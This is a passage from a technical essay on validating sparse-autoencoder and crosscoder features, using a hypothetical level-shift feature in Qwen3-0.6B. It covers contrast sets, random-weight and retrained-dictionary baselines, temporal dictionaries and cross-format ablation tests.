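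The sentences should cross numerals with change, so that each occurs both with and without the other:

| | Reports a change | Reports no change |
|---|---|---|
| With numerals | "The ferry carried 200 passengers a day until June and has carried 900 since." | "The ferry carries 200 passengers a day and the train carries 900." |
| Without numerals | "The ferry was nearly empty until June and has been full since." | "The ferry is nearly empty and the train is full." |

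A feature that responded to the words "until" and "since" could be mistaken for a detector of change on these four sentences. Other sets of sentences should therefore describe changes in different words, and some should use "until" and "since" where nothing changes, as in "The shop is open until six and has been in the family since the war."

A feature is also more likely to be active somewhere in a longer sentence. A feature active at random on 1% of tokens would be active somewhere in 18% of sentences with 20 tokens and in 33% of those with 40. A numeral often takes up several tokens, so the sentences with numerals need to have fewer words to match the others in token count.

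Sentences written for a test all sound somewhat alike, so the researcher also needs ordinary text from more than one source. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at the sentences that most strongly activated single neurons in BERT, an older language model from Google. Neuron 221 seemed to encode a different simple concept in each of three collections of text. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) describes the concepts that Bolukbasi and colleagues found in different collections as entirely unrelated.

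Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest distinguishing directions that track a concept within one dataset from directions that track it across datasets. All the published passages for feature 1712 come from Wikipedia, where many paragraphs list dates, capacities and distances. Running the same search on news, company reports and fiction would show whether the label "measurements" fits the feature in general or only on Wikipedia.

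### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a researcher writes 200 sentences for each of the four combinations and counts how many activate a feature. The rates below are invented.

| | Change | No change |
|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 80% | 75% |
| No numerals | 10% | 8% |

To find the effect of numerals, compare the two rows within each column and average the differences. For the effect of change, compare the two columns within each row:

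$$\text{numeral effect} = \frac{(80 - 10) + (75 - 8)}{2} = 68.5$$

$$\text{change effect} = \frac{(80 - 75) + (10 - 8)}{2} = 3.5$$

Numerals raise the rate by 68.5 percentage points and change raises it by 3.5, so the feature detects numerals. With 200 sentences in each group, the margin of error on the change effect is about ±5 points, so the true effect could well be zero and is unlikely to be more than 9 points.

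This feature responds mainly to numerals, not to change, because sentences with numerals and no change activate it almost as often as sentences with both. Someone who saw only the activating sentences could easily mislabel it "numerical change", since 90% of them contain numerals and 52% report a change. The mistake would be even easier to make in ordinary text where reports of change tend to include numbers.

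Average effects can also mislead. A second hypothetical feature might have rates of 80% for sentences with both numerals and change, 10% for sentences with only one of them, and 8% for sentences with neither. The average effects of numerals and change are then both 36 points, which looks like partial support for the claim. But change raises the rate by 70 points among sentences with numerals and by only 2 among sentences without them, so this feature detects numerical reports of change. A general detector of change in prose would need to show a large change effect both with and without numerals, so a study should publish all four rates.

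### Count false alarms and misses at every strength

A false alarm occurs when the feature activates without a change in level, and a miss occurs when it stays inactive during one. The ten examples that activate the feature most strongly can't include any misses, because the feature is active in all of them. They also provide little evidence about false alarms if the feature behaves differently at lower activation strengths.

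False alarms matter more when level shifts are rare. Suppose 2% of windows contain a level shift, and a feature is active on 90% of those and 10% of the rest, which are good rates by most standards. Correct detections would make up 1.8% of all windows and false alarms 9.8%, so only about one in six active windows would contain a level shift. The ten windows with the strongest activations could still all be perfect examples, so checking only those could miss the false alarms.

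To cover the feature's whole range of activity, a researcher could sort the active windows and passages into ten groups from weakest to strongest, draw the same number from each, and add some inactive ones. People would then mark which ones contain a level shift, without knowing how active the feature was. If only the top group consists of level shifts, the name "level shift" applies only to strong activity, and the study should state the threshold. Researchers often skip this work. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) acknowledges that a neuron's strongest activity could be misleading if it came from only one kind of text, but leaves activity below the maximum range to future work.

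A label can also be accurate without identifying a single feature. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) reanalysed 722 features that experts had labelled by hand in two small language models, using only 235 different labels. "Plural nouns" alone applied to 101 features, spread over 18 combinations of layer and component. On average, knowing a feature's label leaves about as much uncertainty as a choice among seven features. Many of the labels concern singular and plural forms, a narrow part of grammar, so a more varied collection of features might have fewer duplicate labels.

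The usual way to score a feature's label is to have a judge, normally another language model, read the label and guess which texts activate the feature. This method can't distinguish two features that have the same label and are active on the same texts, because they get the same score. Features that are only similar can also both score well.

McCann proposes a stricter score that compares each feature with its neighbours, the features that tend to be active on the same texts. A judge sees the feature's label and two texts, one that activates only the feature and one that activates only a neighbour, and picks the text that fits the label better. A label that suits both features equally well scores about 50%, which is chance. McCann has not run this test with a judge, but it would suit feature 1712 well. If a judge can't use the label "detects a change in level" to tell that feature's texts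 from those of a neighbouring feature for dates or rates, the label adds nothing to "active on passages with numbers".

### Find out what chance and untrained networks produce

Some apparent agreement between formats is bound to occur. Unrelated activity at feature 1712's firing rates would already overlap on about a fifth of the windows. Each of these controls removes one possible source of a result and keeps the others:

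| Control | What stays the same | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Pair each decimal string with the bins of a different series | both firing rates | the link between the two versions of a series |
| Shuffle the values within each series | every value, the mean and the spread | the order, and with it the lasting jump |
| Swap sentences between passages | the wording of each sentence | accounts of before and after that span several sentences |
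| Give the model random weights | the inputs and the architecture | everything the model learned |
| Hold the dictionary close to random directions | the model | much of what the dictionary learned |

If a feature is as active on shuffled series as on the originals, it isn't detecting level shifts. Lower activity on the shuffled series doesn't prove that it is, because shuffling also breaks up long runs of one value, which the feature may be detecting instead. The constant series test for this because they contain long runs but no level shifts.

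Comparing a trained model with a copy that has random weights is a surprisingly demanding test. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Another language model wrote a description of each sampled feature, then used the description to judge whether marked tokens activate the feature. The scores for the trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model, but the trained network scored higher in the smallest. Qwen3-0.6B is between these two in size, so it would need its own random-weight baseline.

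Heap and colleagues also gave every occurrence of a token a fresh random vector, and the scores fell almost to chance. Apparently a feature can look interpretable even if the network has learned nothing, as long as each token has a consistent vector. However, features in the later layers of trained networks were active on a wider variety of tokens, while those in the random networks stayed tied to one or a few.

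A random network that receives binned series might produce a feature for token 614 and its neighbours. The windows that activate this feature most could all show jumps to a high plateau, because such windows contain many high tokens. Sentences without numerals are a more useful comparison, because a random network should not produce a feature with a large change effect in them.

Some of a feature's structure can also come from the dictionary itself. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and fixed part of the dictionary at random values. The restricted dictionaries scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. In one version, each feature's direction could turn by at most 37° from its random starting point, which still allows up to 36% of the direction's squared length to come from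 training. But if a dictionary like that also yielded a feature that seemed to link jumps with measurements, the link would be weak evidence about Qwen3-0.6B.

People sometimes find connections by chance, and a blind matching test can measure how often. Participants would see the plots for one feature next to five sets of passages and try to pick the one set that belongs to it. The test would cover all 30 high-ranking features, not just the four with the clearest links. Guessing would give six correct answers on average, and 11 or more only about 3% of the time. A good result would show that people can recognise a connection, but the connection could still be trivial, such as large numbers in both the plots and the passages.

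### Train the dictionary again

A feature that has passed the earlier tests might still be a product of one training run of the dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries that differed only in the random seed. They matched the features of two dictionaries one to one and counted a pair as shared if both the encoder and the decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two seeds shared 42% of their features for Pythia-160M and 30% for Llama 3 8B, where each dictionary had about 131,000 features. With nine seeds for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a dictionary had no match in any of the other eight dictionaries.

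The overlap was higher for smaller dictionaries and longer training. It was lower when more features could be active at once, and lower with TopK than with older methods. The crosscoder with feature 1712 has only 4,096 features, which should help, but it uses TopK and allows 64 active features, so someone has to measure its stability. At 12.6 million parameters and 3,000 training windows per layer, ten more runs would take little compute.

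The claim can still hold if feature 1712 has no close match in a new dictionary. Paulo and Belrose found unmatched features that were easy to interpret, so a single run can miss interpretable features. The new dictionary may also represent the same concept with a different set of features. A better check is to repeat the contrast test in every new dictionary and see whether any feature, or small group of features, has a large change effect in both prose and series.

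Changing the size of the dictionary tests the last rival explanation in the table. If feature 1712 combines two unrelated uses, a dictionary with 16,000 features could give jumps and measurements separate features. A split wouldn't be conclusive, since larger dictionaries sometimes split general concepts too. But if one of the resulting features were active only on series and the other only on text, the claim that the original feature encoded one concept would have little support.

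A dictionary can also miss features that the model has. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial data from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare, with about 20 active at a time. They tested four types of sparse autoencoder. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7% to 9%. All four reconstructed about 71% of the variance. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones. Level shifts may be rare in both text and series, so Qwen3-0.6B could have a level-shift feature even if the dictionary has no clean one.

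For the same reason, a miss in one format may be the dictionary's fault. The penalty in older crosscoders made many features look exclusive to one model when both models had them. Minder and colleagues found these cases with a method they call latent scaling. They took a feature's activation $z(x)$ and its decoder vector $d$ from the model it seemed to belong to, and looked for the multiple $\beta$ that best fitted the other model's hidden states $h$ on the same inputs:

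$$\beta = \underset{b}{\arg\min} \sum_x \left\lVert b\, z(x)\, d - h(x) \right\rVert^2$$

They divided this by the value for the feature's own model. A ratio near 0 means the other model lacks the feature, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it to the same degree.

Minder and colleagues focused on features specific to one model and left shared ones relatively unexplored, but their method could work here. It could be applied to the windows where feature 1712 is active for decimal strings but inactive for bins. If the feature's direction still helps explain the hidden states for the bins, the finetuned model represents the same thing there and the dictionary has assigned it to other features. The method needs matched inputs, so testing text would require sentences that describe particular series.

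### Dictionaries that take order into account

A standard sparse autoencoder encodes each hidden state separately, but it could still learn a feature for a level shift, which is a relation between earlier and later values. The model carries information forward from earlier positions, so the hidden state at one value may record that the level changed a while ago. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager et al., 2025) found that the preceding 500 tokens can account for up to 80% of the variance in a language model's hidden state.

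The problem lies in the training loss, which adds up a penalty for active features position by position. Lubana and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to assuming that the features active at one position carry no information about those active at the next. It also amounts to assuming that every position needs about the same number of features, although they found that hidden states vary in more independent ways as a text goes on.

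If the limit on active features is too low, two nearly identical hidden states can have different active features. On the plateau after a jump, a dictionary might use one feature for the first twenty values and another for the next twenty, even if the model represented the new level throughout. Feature 1712 would then seem to detect only half the plateau.

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how long hidden states continue to point partly in a feature's direction after the feature has been active. This trace lasted a few tokens for some features and much longer for others. It faded faster in a control text made by joining sentences from different documents. The hidden states therefore contain lasting information that a standard dictionary doesn't show.

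Three recent designs try to capture it, and each would probably treat a level shift differently.

*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling et al., 2025) reserves 20% of the features for slowly changing content. An extra loss term encourages these features to be similar at neighbouring tokens of one text and different between texts. On exam questions, the reserved features grouped tokens by subject, while the other 80% grouped them by part of speech. In a series with a jump, the reserved features should represent a steady level well, but the loss discourages them from changing at the jump.

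Lubana and colleagues split each hidden state into a part that is predictable from the model's earlier hidden states and a part that is new. An unexpected jump in a series would presumably appear first in the new part. Once the series settled at the higher level, that level would become predictable and move to the other part. A researcher looking for one level-shift feature might then find two, one for the jump and one for the higher level that follows.

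Luo and colleagues object that both designs decide in advance which features are slow. Theirs learns a persistence $\lambda$ between 0 and 0.999 for each feature. The feature's state $s_t$ mixes its previous state with its current activation $a_t$:

$$s_t = \lambda s_{t-1} + (1 - \lambda) a_t$$

Suppose a feature has a persistence of 0.9 and an activation of 1 on every high value and 0 on every low one. Its state then develops like this:

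| Series | At the first high value | 9 values later | 19 values later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting jump | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Spike | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| High from the start | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.88 |

The state distinguishes a lasting jump from a spike, which the activation at the first high value can't do. But every sequence starts with a state of zero, so a series that is high from its first value gives the same numbers as a jump. Adding persistence to a detector of high values therefore only makes it a detector of lasting high values. The researcher still needs constant high series in the contrast set, whatever kind of dictionary they use.

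All three groups developed their methods on text, so their usefulness for numerical series is still a guess.

### Intervene in one format and predict the other

If a feature has passed every test so far, it tracks changes in level. The next step is to test whether the model uses it. Researchers have already intervened on number codes, addition and periodic series, and the same tools would work for a single feature. The most important precaution is to make every choice, including layer, position and strength, in one format and then apply those choices unchanged in the other. Otherwise a researcher can keep trying settings until both formats show an effect.

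Text and decimal strings are the cleanest pair to test, since the original Qwen3-0.6B takes both as input and the crosscoder has one decoder vector for that model. The researcher would first look for simple level shifts that the model continues correctly, because it generally forecasts badly from digits and an ablation shows little when the forecast is already wrong. Removing the feature after the jump should move the forecast back towards the old level, and should have much less effect on forecasts for a constant series or a trend.

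The next step is to test the prediction on prose. Given the passage "The reservoir stood at 2 metres until May and has stood at 10 since. In July it stood at", the intact model should favour 10. Removing the feature at the same layer and in the same way as before should shift probability from 10 to 2. In "After the merger the office was twice as loud, and it stayed that way. These days the office is", it should shift probability from words like "noisy" towards words like "quiet". It should hardly affect passages that mention the same numbers but describe no change. The researcher should then repeat the experiment in reverse, making the choices on text and testing the prediction on series.

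For binned input, the best model is again the finetuned version that kept the original 28 layers, because the researcher can then remove the same direction from the same weights in all three formats.

The researcher should compare the damage from removing feature 1712 with the two baselines that the Chronos ablations needed, a complete reconstruction and random features of similar strength, and with the neighbours from McCann's test. If removing a feature for dates damages the reservoir passage as much, feature 1712 has no special role in it.

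A dictionary held near random values is also a good baseline for interventions. Korznikov and colleagues found that such dictionaries scored 0.73 on a standard test of precise edits to a model's output, while fully trained ones scored 0.72. So an intervention can succeed along a direction that training barely shaped. This success shows that the direction affects the output, but the direction may not be a unit in the model's computation.

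If removing the feature worsens forecasts of level shifts but doesn't change the model's output on the prose passages, the model uses the feature for series, and the feature's activity on text is probably incidental. If removing it has no effect in either format, the model may ignore the feature, or other features may carry the same information. To distinguish these, the researcher could also remove the other features that respond to level shifts and check whether the forecasts get worse.
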